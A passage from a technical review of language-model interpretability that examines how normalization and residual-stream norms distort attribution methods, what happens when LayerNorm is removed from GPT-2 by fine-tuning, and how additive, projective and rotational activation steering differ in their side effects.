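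The better causal evidence on uncertainty comes from editing neurons rather than norms. When Baroni and colleagues removed the three strongest entropy neurons from GPT-2 Medium, the entropy of its predictions fell by more than 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. But removing these neurons changes the residual stream's direction as well as its norm.

Zhang and colleagues also use the norm to improve reasoning, with an average relative gain of 4.51% across benchmarks. One method repeats a layer when a vector's norm is unusually large, and another adds an earlier large-norm vector to the current one. Both change the direction of the residual stream, so their success doesn't show that the norm is responsible. A third method generates several answers and selects the one with the highest sum of norms over its tokens. That sum grows with the number of tokens, so the method may be favoring longer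 answers.

It is also hard to isolate the effect of the norm when it is controlled during training. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) reports that small networks learn the general rule behind an algorithmic task sooner when a penalty keeps their activations near a fixed length. The paper calls its explanation correlational because the penalty also preserves the variety of features and leads to flatter minima of the loss.

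### Lengthening a steered vector

Aparin and Gaintseva varied the norm more gently, in seven models. At one layer, three quarters of the way through the network, they rotated every token's vector toward the direction of a concept, such as positive sentiment, until its cosine with that direction reached a chosen value. They then multiplied the rotated vector by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. Because every factor is positive and each token is edited only once, comparing results across factors isolates the effect of the norm much better than eight random edits do.

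Scores for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity varied little with the scaling factor, by at most about 2.5 percentage points. But under a strong rotation (cosine 0.7), lengthening the vectors by 20% reduced perplexity on ordinary text by a factor of about 1.8 compared with keeping their original norm.

Multiplying a vector by 1.2 enlarges the concept and everything else in it equally, which doesn't support Aparin and Gaintseva's suggestion that a longer vector has more room for other information. It does reduce the relative weight of what later layers add to the vector, by a sixth. The last quarter of the network computes these additions from a vector that the rotation has made unusual. Some of them may be harmful, in which case reducing their weight would limit the damage. If so, lengthening an unsteered vector should bring no such benefit, and halving the later additions to a steered vector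 should have the same effect as doubling its norm.

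## Attribution errors from a fixed normalization scale, and models without normalization

Removing any component from a transformer changes the norm of the residual stream, which changes the scale that the next normalization applies to all the other components' outputs. Researchers measuring how much each component contributed to a prediction usually ignore this effect: they record the normalization scale during an ordinary run and treat it as a constant.

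In GPT-2 Small, the average error from treating the normalization scale as fixed was about half the average effect of an attention head. Some researchers have therefore fine-tuned models to work with a truly constant scale. This eliminates the error at the final layer and shows what a model loses without normalization.

### Contributions that add up

The final residual stream vector r is the sum of the embedding and all the writes, c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. LayerNorm's mean subtraction, gain and bias are linear or constant, so researchers can merge them into the neighboring weights. Only the division by the normalization scale S remains. If u is a token's row of the unembedding, the token's logit is, apart from a constant,

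ℓ = u·r / S = u·c₁/S + u·c₂/S + … + u·cₙ/S

Each term on the right is the direct logit attribution of one component:

DLA(c) = u·c / S

These terms add up exactly to the logit, and a single run of the model is enough to compute all of them. Both properties depend on using the same S for every component.

To find a component's true direct effect, one subtracts its write from the final vector and computes the new scale S′:

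DE(c) = u·r/S − u·(r − c)/S′

Suppose component A writes (3, 0), component B writes (3, 8), and the token's row of the unembedding is (10, 0). The stream vector is the sum, (6, 8), which has norm 10. If we ignore the constant factor √d, RMSNorm divides the vector by its norm, so the logit is 6.

| Component removed | Direct logit attribution | Remaining vector | Norm | New logit | Direct effect |
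|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | (3, 8) | 8.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 | (3, 0) | 3 | 10 | −4 |

Direct logit attribution gives A and B equal credit. But removing B raises the logit from 6 to 10, because most of B's output is orthogonal to this logit's unembedding direction, and that part only increases the norm.

The direct effects add up to −1.5, not to the logit of 6. For a component with a small write, the direct effect is approximately

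DE(c) ≈ DLA(c) − ℓ · (r·c)/‖r‖²

The fraction (r·c)/‖r‖² measures how much of the stream's length comes from c, and these fractions sum to one over all components. The right-hand sides therefore sum to ℓ − ℓ = 0, as scale invariance requires. No method can give contributions that both sum to the logit and match the effect of removing a component.

The formula also implies that freezing the scale causes the largest attribution errors at tokens with large logits, for components that supply much of the norm. Entropy neurons are an extreme case.

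### Self-repair by the final LayerNorm

When researchers ablate an attention head, the correct token's logit often falls by less than the head's direct logit attribution. If the attribution is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model compensated for the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this self-repair by replacing a head's output with its output on unrelated text. They found that the final LayerNorm does a considerable part of the compensating, though they had expected later blocks to do nearly all of it.

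If no later block responds to the ablation, the logit changes by

Δℓ = (S/S′ − 1)·ℓ + (S/S′)·ΔDLA

The first term comes from the change in scale, and it is positive if ℓ is positive and the ablation shortens the residual stream vector. The second term is the loss of the head's own contribution. Suppose the logit is 10, the ablation completely removes an attribution of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31, and the 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss.

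Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream gets shorter because its components are correlated. A head that strongly promotes the correct token usually does so alongside other components, so its output points partly in the same direction as the stream. Removing that output shortens the stream, and replacing it with an output from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length.

In Pythia, the attention and feed-forward blocks of a layer run in parallel, so only the final normalization follows a last-layer head, and any self-repair must come from it. One last-layer head in Pythia-160M was tested on the 2% of tokens where its attribution was highest. The normalization scale fell at 91% of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with one from unrelated text, at 99% when it was replaced with the head's average output, and at 100% when it was set to zero. For one such head, setting the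 output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token, as with component B above.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over heads in many layers of several models. They describe this figure as directional rather than precise. For each selected token, they divided the part restored by LayerNorm by the head's direct effect, then clipped the result to between 0% and 100% before averaging. Clipping hides cases in which LayerNorm made the loss of effect worse or overcompensated for it. An average of 30% could also mean that LayerNorm restored the whole effect at 30% of tokens and none of it at the others.

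Elsewhere the paper describes the 30% as LayerNorm's share of all self-repair, which differs from the share of a head's effect that LayerNorm restores. If the whole model restores 60% of a head's effect and LayerNorm restores 30% of that effect, LayerNorm accounts for half of the self-repair. The paper's calculation supports describing the 30% as a share of the head's effect.

Feed-forward neurons account for some of the rest. If a neuron normally cancels 70% of a head's contribution, ablating the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 30% of that contribution. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

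The term "repair" overstates LayerNorm's role here. A smaller scale enlarges the logits of wrong tokens too, so it can restore confidence but can't return the correct token to first place. Freezing the scale therefore doesn't change the estimate of which token the model would rank first without the head, but it does distort the estimate of that token's probability.

Rushing and Nanda regard LayerNorm's contribution as a side effect of how ablations change the norm, not something the model has learned to do. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the norm most, or freezing LayerNorm during the ablation. Freezing the scale separates the effect of losing the head's content from the effect of a change in norm that ordinary text might never produce.

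### Frozen scales in circuit tracing

Direct logit attribution covers only the last step of the computation, but circuit tracing applies the same simplification to all the layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce a block's output from a small number of interpretable features. For a given prompt, they also froze the attention weights and all the normalization scales. The input to each feature is then exactly a sum of contributions from earlier features, embeddings and error terms, so they can draw these contributions as a graph.

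*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used an earlier method of this kind, multiplying each feature vector by a constant estimated by comparing the norm of the activations before and after LayerNorm. The practice has since spread to other kinds of models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes the normalization scales in Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes both images and text as input. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It recomputes LayerNorm's mean, which is a linear operation, and freezes only the denominator.

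*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) calls the direct effects computed in this way exact, while noting that they omit a feature's influence on attention weights. They also omit its influence on the normalization scales, so they are exact only for the frozen model. In the original model, a feature that writes a long vector weakens the input to every other feature that reads from the same token, but the graph has no edge for this effect. An entropy neuron would appear in the graph with almost no connection to the output. A feature that triggers a massive activation would be connected to whatever reads the spike channels, but the graph would not show how it shrinks all the other channels.

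Ameisen and colleagues warn that a frozen model can match the original's output on a prompt without using the same mechanisms. To check their graphs, they changed the activity of individual features and compared the results with the graphs' predictions. The two generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations. This kind of test can detect errors from the frozen scales if the model recomputes them during the test. But it doesn't separate these errors from those caused by the transcoders or the frozen attention weights, so it is hard to tell how much the scales contribute.

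### Replacing LayerNorm with a constant

Baroni and colleagues made the scale actually constant by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with its average over many tokens. The motive, given in a precursor of this work, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), is that LayerNorm had long hindered both direct logit attribution and attribution patching, a method discussed below.

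Replacing every LayerNorm at once damaged the models beyond repair, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time while fine-tuning the model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They started with the normalizations at the inputs to the feed-forward blocks, layer by layer, then replaced those at the inputs to the queries and keys, those at the inputs to the values, and lastly the model's final normalization. In GPT-2 Small, they made the first replacement at step 20 and the last at step 104, and ended fine-tuning at step 300, after about 157 million tokens. An additional loss term penalized differences in standard deviation between tokens.

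As a control, the researchers kept LayerNorm in each model and fine-tuned it for the same number of steps. The table shows the loss on OpenWebText and on a filtered version of The Pile, a more varied collection of text.

| Model | OpenWebText, with LayerNorm | OpenWebText, without | Filtered Pile, with LayerNorm | Filtered Pile, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
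| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, removing LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.014 to 0.067, and longer fine-tuning did not eliminate the increase. Moving from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium lowers the loss by 0.27, about four times the increase for the smallest model.

The filtered version of the Pile excludes every sequence containing a token that never occurs in OpenWebText, such as a tab, so the remaining text resembles the fine-tuning data. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Large raised the loss by 0.009 on this filtered version and by 0.127 on the unfiltered Pile.

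For GPT-2 XL, the average loss on the unfiltered Pile was 130, compared with 2.47 for the control. The model did about as well as the original on almost all of the text, and three of the 10,000 sequences caused the difference. These sequences contain characters such as tabs and page breaks, in combinations that did not appear during fine-tuning. The loss on single tokens in them reached about 5 million, whereas uniform guessing would give 10.8.

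A loss of 5 million requires some wrong token's logit to exceed the correct token's by about 5 million. The final LayerNorm prevents this by limiting the length of the vector that the unembedding receives. With a fixed divisor, that length has no limit, so if the residual stream grows out of control, the logits do too.

### Attribution after the removal

Baroni and colleagues measured the error of direct logit attribution by comparing it with the true direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, across 1,000 sequences. They divided the average absolute difference by the average absolute direct effect. The error was 49% in the original model (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%), 58% in the control, and zero in the model without LayerNorm.

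The zero follows from the definitions, because S and S′ are now equal. The 49% is the informative result, but it applies only to zero ablation, which subtracts the head's whole write and often changes the norm more than other ablations do. The error might be smaller if the comparison replaced the head's output with its average. This could vary between heads, since Rushing and Nanda found one last-layer head in GPT-2 Small for which zero ablation changed the scale much more than the alternatives did, and another for which all the ablations changed it about equally.

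The exact attributions also describe the fine-tuned model. Baroni and colleagues consider its internals similar enough to the original's for it to serve as a stand-in, but advise caution because the internals aren't identical.

Attribution patching, by contrast, did not improve. It is a fast approximation of activation patching, which needs a separate run for every activation it replaces. With f for the measured output, attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing a corrupted activation with a clean one from the gradient:

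Δf ≈ ∇f(a_corrupted) · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

Normalization can make this estimate very inaccurate. Suppose the corrupted vector is (10, 0), the clean one is (0, 10), and the output is the first entry divided by the vector's norm. Patching changes the output from 1 to 0, a change of −1. But the gradient at (10, 0) is zero, because a small change to the first entry alters only the vector's length, which normalization removes, and a small change to the second has almost no effect on the output. The estimated change is therefore 0. With a fixed divisor of 10, the estimate would be −1, which is correct.

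Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching on 480 prompts that GPT-2 Small must complete with the correct one of two names. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where the estimates are known to be poor. Removing LayerNorm lowered their accuracy by 0.026 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. In this task, most of the error must come from other nonlinear operations, such as the softmax in attention and the activation functions of neurons. The experiment covers one simple task in the smallest GPT-2, so normalization could still be a major source of error in other tasks or models.

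### Overconfidence

Removing LayerNorm made GPT-2 Medium more confident, lowering the average entropy of its predictions from 2.86 to 2.53. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, nearly doubled from 0.019 to 0.034. The paper gives the first error as 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so the decimal point must be misplaced.

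The entropy neurons' loss of function is an obvious possible cause. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three neurons as the strongest in all three versions of GPT-2 Medium. After LayerNorm was removed, these neurons still had large output weights that pointed mostly into the effective null space, but ablating them no longer affected the loss or the entropy. This is strong evidence that they work through the normalization scale. It also shows that a neuron can lose its function while keeping its output weights, a change that Du and colleagues' comparison of weights could not have detected.

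But these neurons are only part of the explanation. In the fine-tuned control of GPT-2 Small, ablating the three strongest lowered the entropy to about 2.785, the level of the model without LayerNorm, but the losses of the two models still differed by about 0.06.

Fine-tuning may also be responsible for part of the change. Baroni and colleagues compare GPT-2 Medium's entropy with that of the original model, not the control. For GPT-2 XL they report all three versions:

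| GPT-2 XL | Entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 2.381 | 0.025 |

Here the control is more confident than the model without LayerNorm, and the calibration error rises by only 0.003. The paper still describes all its models without LayerNorm as significantly overconfident. That description fits GPT-2 Medium much better than GPT-2 XL.

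In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) offer a further explanation based on training. If the correct token already has the highest logit, multiplying all the logits by a number above one lowers the loss. With a final normalization, the model cannot scale up its logits by lengthening the last stream vector. They prove that without one, a small step along the gradient lengthens the vector whenever the correct token has the highest logit.

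They observed this in small models trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Without a final normalization, the logits grew rapidly. Adding a loss term that tied the scale of the last vector to a fixed target largely stopped the growth. Baroni and colleagues' loss term limits growth less because its target is the current batch average, which keeps the tokens' scales close to one another but allows them all to grow together. A fixed target might therefore preserve calibration better. Comparing the calibration errors of the two sets of models could test this.

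### Shorter first tokens and nearly as many sinks

In GPT-2 Medium, the norm of the first token's vector normally grows from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout the network, much like the norms of other tokens. A long vector is harmless when each block normalizes its input, but with a fixed divisor it would reach the next block at its full length, far outside the range that the block's weights can handle.

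The share of heads that used the first token as an attention sink fell much less, from 55.3% to 45.3%. Models that other researchers trained from scratch with different normalization designs also had many sinks and comparatively small activations. The GPT-2 Medium result shows that a model that has already learned to mark its first token with a very long vector can lose most of that length and keep most of its sinks after only 500 steps of fine-tuning.

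Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in experiments without the additional loss term, which pushes the model toward equal norms and might otherwise explain the change.

The loss term penalizes differences in norm that could carry information, so equal norms in these models without LayerNorm are weak evidence that storing information in the norm isn't useful in a transformer. Without this penalty, the models would be a good place to look for such information, because doubling a stream vector's length doubles its keys and values, apart from constant terms, so the norm directly affects the next block's computation.

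### Whether a trained model needs normalization

Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The average loss on familiar text supports this, but the calibration of GPT-2 Medium and the failures of GPT-2 XL on unfamiliar characters show that LayerNorm has some effects that the average loss does not capture.

Later removals suggest that the catastrophic failures, at least, are avoidable. Kanavalau and colleagues blend each normalization with a fixed scaling and move all of them gradually from the first to the second:

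output = g · (normalized vector) + (1 − g) · (vector times a constant)

All the normalizations share one gate g, which falls from 1 to 0, so they don't have to be replaced one by one. One set of GPT-2 models was fine-tuned with the final normalization in place and another without any normalization.

| GPT-2 XL | OpenWebText | Unfiltered Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Control with LayerNorm | 2.480 | 2.467 |
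| Baroni and colleagues, no LayerNorm | 2.505 | 130.2 |
| Kanavalau and colleagues, final LayerNorm kept | 2.514 | 2.530 |
| Kanavalau and colleagues, no LayerNorm | 2.531 | 2.650 |

In GPT-2 XL, keeping the final normalization gave a lower loss but left direct logit attribution inexact. Removing the final normalization made the attribution exact but raised the loss by a further 0.017 on OpenWebText and 0.12 on the unfiltered Pile.

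*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports an even smaller increase in loss, 0.0087 on OpenWebText. It replaces all 25 normalizations in a model about the size of GPT-2 Small, as part of an effort to let automated solvers check explanations of circuits. But the reported increase compares the final model with its state before 5,000 further steps of fine-tuning, so the additional training may have hidden part of the increase caused by the replacement. Baroni and colleagues' control avoids this problem.

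The largest language model in these experiments is GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. Baroni and colleagues expect their method to scale because GPT-2 XL has twelve times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but needed only about 2.6 times as much fine-tuning data. However, the larger models also required a resource-intensive search for suitable training settings. Massive activations could be a greater obstacle, because with a fixed divisor, the activations of over 2,500 in Llama-2-7B would dominate everything computed at their tokens. Kanavalau and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test outliers like those in large modern models.

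Another objection is that fine-tuning may train the remaining weights to do what LayerNorm did. Removing all of the LayerNorm at once ruins the original models. The fine-tuned models can work without it partly because their tokens' norms have become more alike, and when all norms are equal, dividing by a constant gives the same result as dividing by each token's own scale. These experiments show that a separate normalization step can be removed after some retraining, but not that a transformer works well when its norms vary freely.

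One could test for such a substitute by doubling the residual stream at one token in an early layer of a model without LayerNorm. If later blocks bring the norm back toward its usual value, they have learned to regulate it. If the excess persists and the predictions get worse, the model has no substitute and depends on residual vectors of nearly constant length.

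## Side effects of adding, removing or rotating a direction

Researchers can steer a language model by editing one direction in its residual stream, for example to make its answers more cheerful or more formal. The edit also changes the normalization scale, so the next block receives every other feature at a different strength. Some of the effect credited to the direction may therefore come from this change in the other features.

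Several newer methods rotate the residual stream vector instead of adding to it, which keeps its norm constant but can still change other features. These methods have outperformed simple addition on several benchmarks, but the methods compared usually differ in more than their effect on the norm. In the most direct test, restoring the original norm after an addition changed little.

### Three edits and what they do to other features

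Let x be a stream vector with norm r, and s a unit vector for some concept, such as positive sentiment. Researchers usually find s by averaging the activations on two contrasting sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. The three common edits are

addition: x ← x + αs
projection: x ← x − (s·x)s
rotation: x ← r(γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

Here α sets the strength of the addition, v is the direction of the part of x perpendicular to s, and γ is the target cosine with s. Projection removes the component along s. Rotation sets that component to a chosen size and rescales the rest to keep the norm at r.

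*Angular Steering* (2025) points out that addition and projection are also rotations once normalization fixes the length. Addition can turn the activation x toward the direction s by any angle below 180 degrees, while projection always leaves x 90 degrees from s. The next block in a pre-norm model therefore receives the same input from an addition as from a rotation that ends at the same angle.

If the edit changes the cosine between x and s from c to c′, normalization multiplies everything perpendicular to s by

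√(1 − c′²) / √(1 − c²)

| Edit | Cosine before | Cosine after | Norm | Other features after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a perpendicular vector as long as x | 0 | 0.71 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| Rotate to the same angle | 0 | 0.71 | unchanged | × 0.71 |
| Project out a component with cosine 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | × 0.8 | × 1.25 |
| Add 0.6r to a vector that points away from s | −0.6 | 0 | × 0.8 | × 1.25 |

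Suppose a vector of norm 10 has a coefficient of 4 for "the subject is plural", and an experimenter adds a perpendicular sentiment vector of length 10. After normalization, the plural feature's share of the vector's length falls from 40% to 28%. If the steered model makes more agreement errors, the cause may be this weaker plural feature rather than an interaction between sentiment and grammar.

Projection can mislead in the opposite way. If a direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the final stream vector but no direct effect on the logits, removing it multiplies the logits by 1.25. This turns logits of (2, 1, 0) into (2.5, 1.25, 0) and raises the top probability from 67% to 73%. Removing any other direction with the same cosine and no direct effect on the logits would do the same, so the increase is not by itself evidence that this direction represents uncertainty.

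The side effect of projection is small for most concepts. Removing a component with a cosine of 0.1 enlarges the rest by 0.5%. Large cosines are more likely if s contains a spike channel or the large average component that all activations in a layer share. Subtracting one average from another usually cancels this shared component.

Adding a direction s to the residual stream leaves the other features at their original length. Rotating the activation toward s preserves its total norm, so the other features shrink as the component along s grows. Rotating an activation that starts perpendicular to s to a cosine of 0.71 with s shortens the other features by 29%, so the same writes from later layers overshadow them more easily.

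### One coefficient, many doses

The effect of adding a vector depends on the norm of the vector it is added to, which varies between layers. In GPT-2 XL, the norm of a typical residual stream vector grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, to nearly five times its initial value. If the total vector a layer adds is perpendicular to the stream vector, it must be about 30% as long as the stream vector to produce 4.5% growth. In some other models, certain layers shorten the stream vector.

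Normalization may explain the growth. To erase old content, a layer must add a vector of exactly the right size, which is hard to compute from a normalized copy. It can more easily add a longer vector that outweighs the old content.

Suppose the residual stream's norm is 100 at layer 5 and 488 at layer 41. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 50 rotates the stream by 27 degrees at layer 5 but only 6 degrees at layer 41. An experimenter who uses the same coefficient at every layer may therefore find the early layers more responsive only because the stream is rotated further there.

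A vector added at layer 5 becomes a smaller share of the residual stream as the stream grows. If it doesn't change the outputs of the layers in between, its share at layer 41 is the same as if it had been added there. Adding it earlier has a larger total effect only if it changes those outputs.

Norms also vary between tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva measured this variation three quarters of the way through seven models. The table gives the standard deviation for four of them, as a percentage of the average norm.

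| Model | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 126.1% | 89.6% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 140.0% | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 99.6% | 21.1% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 478.8% | 11.0% | 7.2% |

The first token causes much of the variation across the prompt in the Llama and Qwen models. In Llama-2-7B, the first token's activation has a norm of about 2,970, so adding a perpendicular vector of length 100 turns it by only 2 degrees. The same addition turns an activation of norm 100 by 45 degrees. Adding a fixed vector throughout a prompt can therefore change the activations at most tokens considerably while barely changing the first token's.

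Even tokens with equal norms can receive different doses. You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, give the change in norm caused by an addition, which in the notation used here is

‖x + αs‖ / ‖x‖ = √(1 + 2αc/r + α²/r²)

Let s be a unit vector and r the norm of an activation x. Adding αs to x with α = 0.6r raises the norm by 17% if x is perpendicular to s and lowers it by 20% if the cosine between them is −0.6. So the same sentiment vector may lengthen the activations of neutral text and shorten those of negative text.

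### Methods that keep the norm constant

Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, observed that activations within a layer tend to have similar norms, and that adding a large vector disrupts this. Their alternative trains a linear classifier in each edited layer to distinguish between activations from true and false answers. If the classifier labels an activation false, the method reflects it across the classifier's boundary. A small neural network then predicts how far to rotate the original activation in the plane containing it and its reflection.

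They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and compared it with inference-time intervention (ITI), which adds a fixed vector to the outputs of selected attention heads. The table shows how often each model picked the one correct answer.

| Model | Unedited | ITI | Reflection only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 29.6% | 33.7% | 30.1% | 51.8% |
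| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 36.4% | 39.9% | 35.9% | 52.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 54.3% | – | 53.8% | 55.0% |

Reflection only reverses the sign of one coefficient, so it keeps the norm exactly and leaves every perpendicular feature unchanged after normalization. Accuracy with reflection stayed within one percentage point of the unedited models, so keeping the norm constant is not enough to produce the full method's improvement, which depends on the learned angle.

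A fairer additive baseline trained a network to predict the vector to add to each activation. It reached 33.7%, 29.3% and 50.6% on the three models, well below the full method on the two Llama models. But this network had to learn from about 370 questions how to predict thousands of numbers, while Pham and Nguyen's network predicts a single angle.

Strong additions severely damaged language modeling. In Llama-3, ITI with a coefficient of 15 raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 12.0 to 17.1, and a coefficient of 50 raised it to 4,303. The full method of Pham and Nguyen left it at 12.0. However, their classifier can leave an activation unedited, while ITI applies the same vector everywhere. Their method may therefore have made few or small edits on this text, in which case the unchanged perplexity would be little evidence that keeping the norm constant helps.

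Spherical Steering turns an activation part of the way toward s along the shortest arc, then restores the original norm, without training a network. A gate makes the turn larger when the activation points away from the truthful direction and switches it off when the activation is already well aligned. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on TruthfulQA was 34.2% without an edit, 36.0% with an added vector and 50.0% with Spherical Steering. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, the figures were 83%, 84% and 95%.

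The gate explains part of the advantage but probably not all of it. You et al. also tested rotation without a gate in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it still beat the additive methods on multiple-choice questions. But the quality of its free-form answers fell sharply at high strength, while the gated version stayed stable.

They also compared ungated rotation with addition by how much each reduced the activations' effective rank, a measure of how evenly they spread over different directions. For the same reduction in rank, rotation gave accuracy 8 to 10 percentage points higher than addition. But matching the reduction in rank doesn't ensure that both edits turn the activations by the same angle. If effective rank was measured before normalization, it also depends on the length of the added vector, most of which normalization removes before the next block.

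Their own results show that rotation can ruin a model's answers even though it leaves every norm unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, they raised the limit on how far an activation could turn toward s, measured as a share of its distance to s.

| Maximum share | Multiple-choice accuracy | Truthful answers | Informative answers | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 27.1% | 37.9% | 95.8% | 36.2% |
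| 0.5 | 33.9% | 59.2% | 91.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.7 | 41.6% | 86.1% | 42.8% | 36.9% |
| 1.0 | 46.2% | 96.9% | 11.7% | 11.4% |

At the highest strength, nearly every answer was truthful but few were informative. This may simply be dilution. An activation rotated all the way to s contains nothing else, so the next block receives no trace of the question at that token. Multiple-choice accuracy kept rising, so a study that measured only that accuracy would have missed the loss of informativeness.

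### Rotations that spare other features

*Angular Steering* rotates x in one fixed plane instead of the plane through x and s. According to *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), this plane contains the steering vector and the main direction of variation among the steering vectors of different layers. The rotation preserves the length of x and of the part of x outside the plane, so it doesn't make that part smaller after normalization.

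Rotating only within a plane limits how far the edit can steer. If a vector of norm 10 has only 3 units of its length in the plane, no rotation there can raise its cosine with s above 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues cite this limit as a reason the method can fail to reach a required alignment.

They measure the side effects of steering as collateral damage, the average of

(f·(y − x))²

over all features f other than the target, where x and y are the vectors before and after the edit, both scaled to length 1. If feature directions are evenly distributed, the damage depends only on how far the vector moves. Rotating straight toward s is then the best way to reach a given cosine. In real models features cluster, so a longer path may disturb fewer of them. The paper's own method looks for such a path, using the typical pattern of activations to decide which directions to avoid.

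In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the correlation between average collateral damage and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. A stronger edit would normally increase damage and reduce accuracy, so edit strength alone could produce much of this correlation. The damage measure includes dilution, because a weakened feature counts as changed, but it doesn't separate dilution from direct overlap between features and s. It also can't detect a change in norm.

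Other recent work also favors keeping the norm constant. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) restores each activation's original norm after steering, on the grounds that norms within a layer are nearly equal. The measurements above support this for the last prompt token in Llama and Qwen but not in Gemma. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) compared a rotation with a matched additive update and found that the rotation protected a model better against harmful prompts. The two updates also moved the activations in different patterns, so the difference in protection may not be due to the norm.

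### Separating the norm from the angle

Aparin and Gaintseva compared adding a direction with adding it and then rescaling each token's activation to its original norm. Both edits give the next block the same input, up to epsilon, and differ only in how much later writes weigh relative to the edited activation. Task scores and perplexity were similar with and without rescaling, so restoring the norm did not reliably make addition safer.

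The result was different when they turned every token's vector to the same cosine γ with s, either by rotating it or by adding as much of s as that token needed. Addition lengthens a vector perpendicular to s by a factor of 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 1.40 at a cosine of 0.7. The two methods again produce identical directions, but at high cosines rotation raised perplexity much more than addition and often caused a larger loss of general knowledge.

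One possible reason is that rotation shortens the other features in the stream, while addition leaves their length unchanged. Aparin and Gaintseva lengthened rotated vectors in an experiment that gives a rough test of this explanation. Multiplying a rotated vector by 1/√(1 − γ²) restores the other features to their original length and makes the vector identical to the result of the addition. If the explanation is right, perplexity should be lowest near this factor.

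| Cosine | Factor that restores other features | Perplexity ratio, original norm | 10% longer | 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

The ratios are relative to the unsteered model's perplexity. Three of the four rows fit the prediction, although at a cosine of 0.7 the best factor may lie beyond the tested range. At a cosine of 0.3, lengthening by 5% should be enough, but lengthening by 20% gave the lowest perplexity in 40 of 70 test runs. The differences in this row are small, but they suggest that reducing the weight of later writes helps by itself.

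At a cosine of 0.7, perplexity was 84 times its normal value even with the longest vectors, so the model had largely lost its ability to predict ordinary text. Steering this strongly also helped less with the task. With the norm unchanged, scores improved by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 at a cosine of 0.5.

It is unclear why restoring the norm does harm here but made little difference after a fixed addition. One difference is that a fixed vector barely turns the first token, while an edit that sets every token to the same cosine turns the first token as far as the others. A rotation by a fixed angle also turns the first token, and it raised perplexity much more than the rescaled addition did, even though both keep the norm constant. Damage to the attention sink could explain part of the harm, but not all of it, because the addition matched to each token also turns the first token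 and does less harm. Repeating the comparison without editing the first token would test whether this damage contributes.

A gate can confound a comparison even when intervention strengths have been matched. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) matched the strength of a rotation to a given amount of addition on neutral sentences, but on the task texts the gate allowed larger interventions for some directions than for others. The paper cautions that part of its result therefore reflects both the geometry of rotation and the gate, and it did not run an ungated version.

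### Controls for norm effects

The next table shows the effects of four controls when an experimenter adds a sentiment vector of length 10 to a perpendicular stream vector of the same length. The two middle columns give fractions of a normalized vector's usual length.

| Run | Other features in the next block's input | Sentiment in that input | Length of other features left in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
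| No edit | 1.00 | 0 | 10 |
| Sentiment vector | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10 |
| Random vector of equal length | 0.71 | 0 | 10 |
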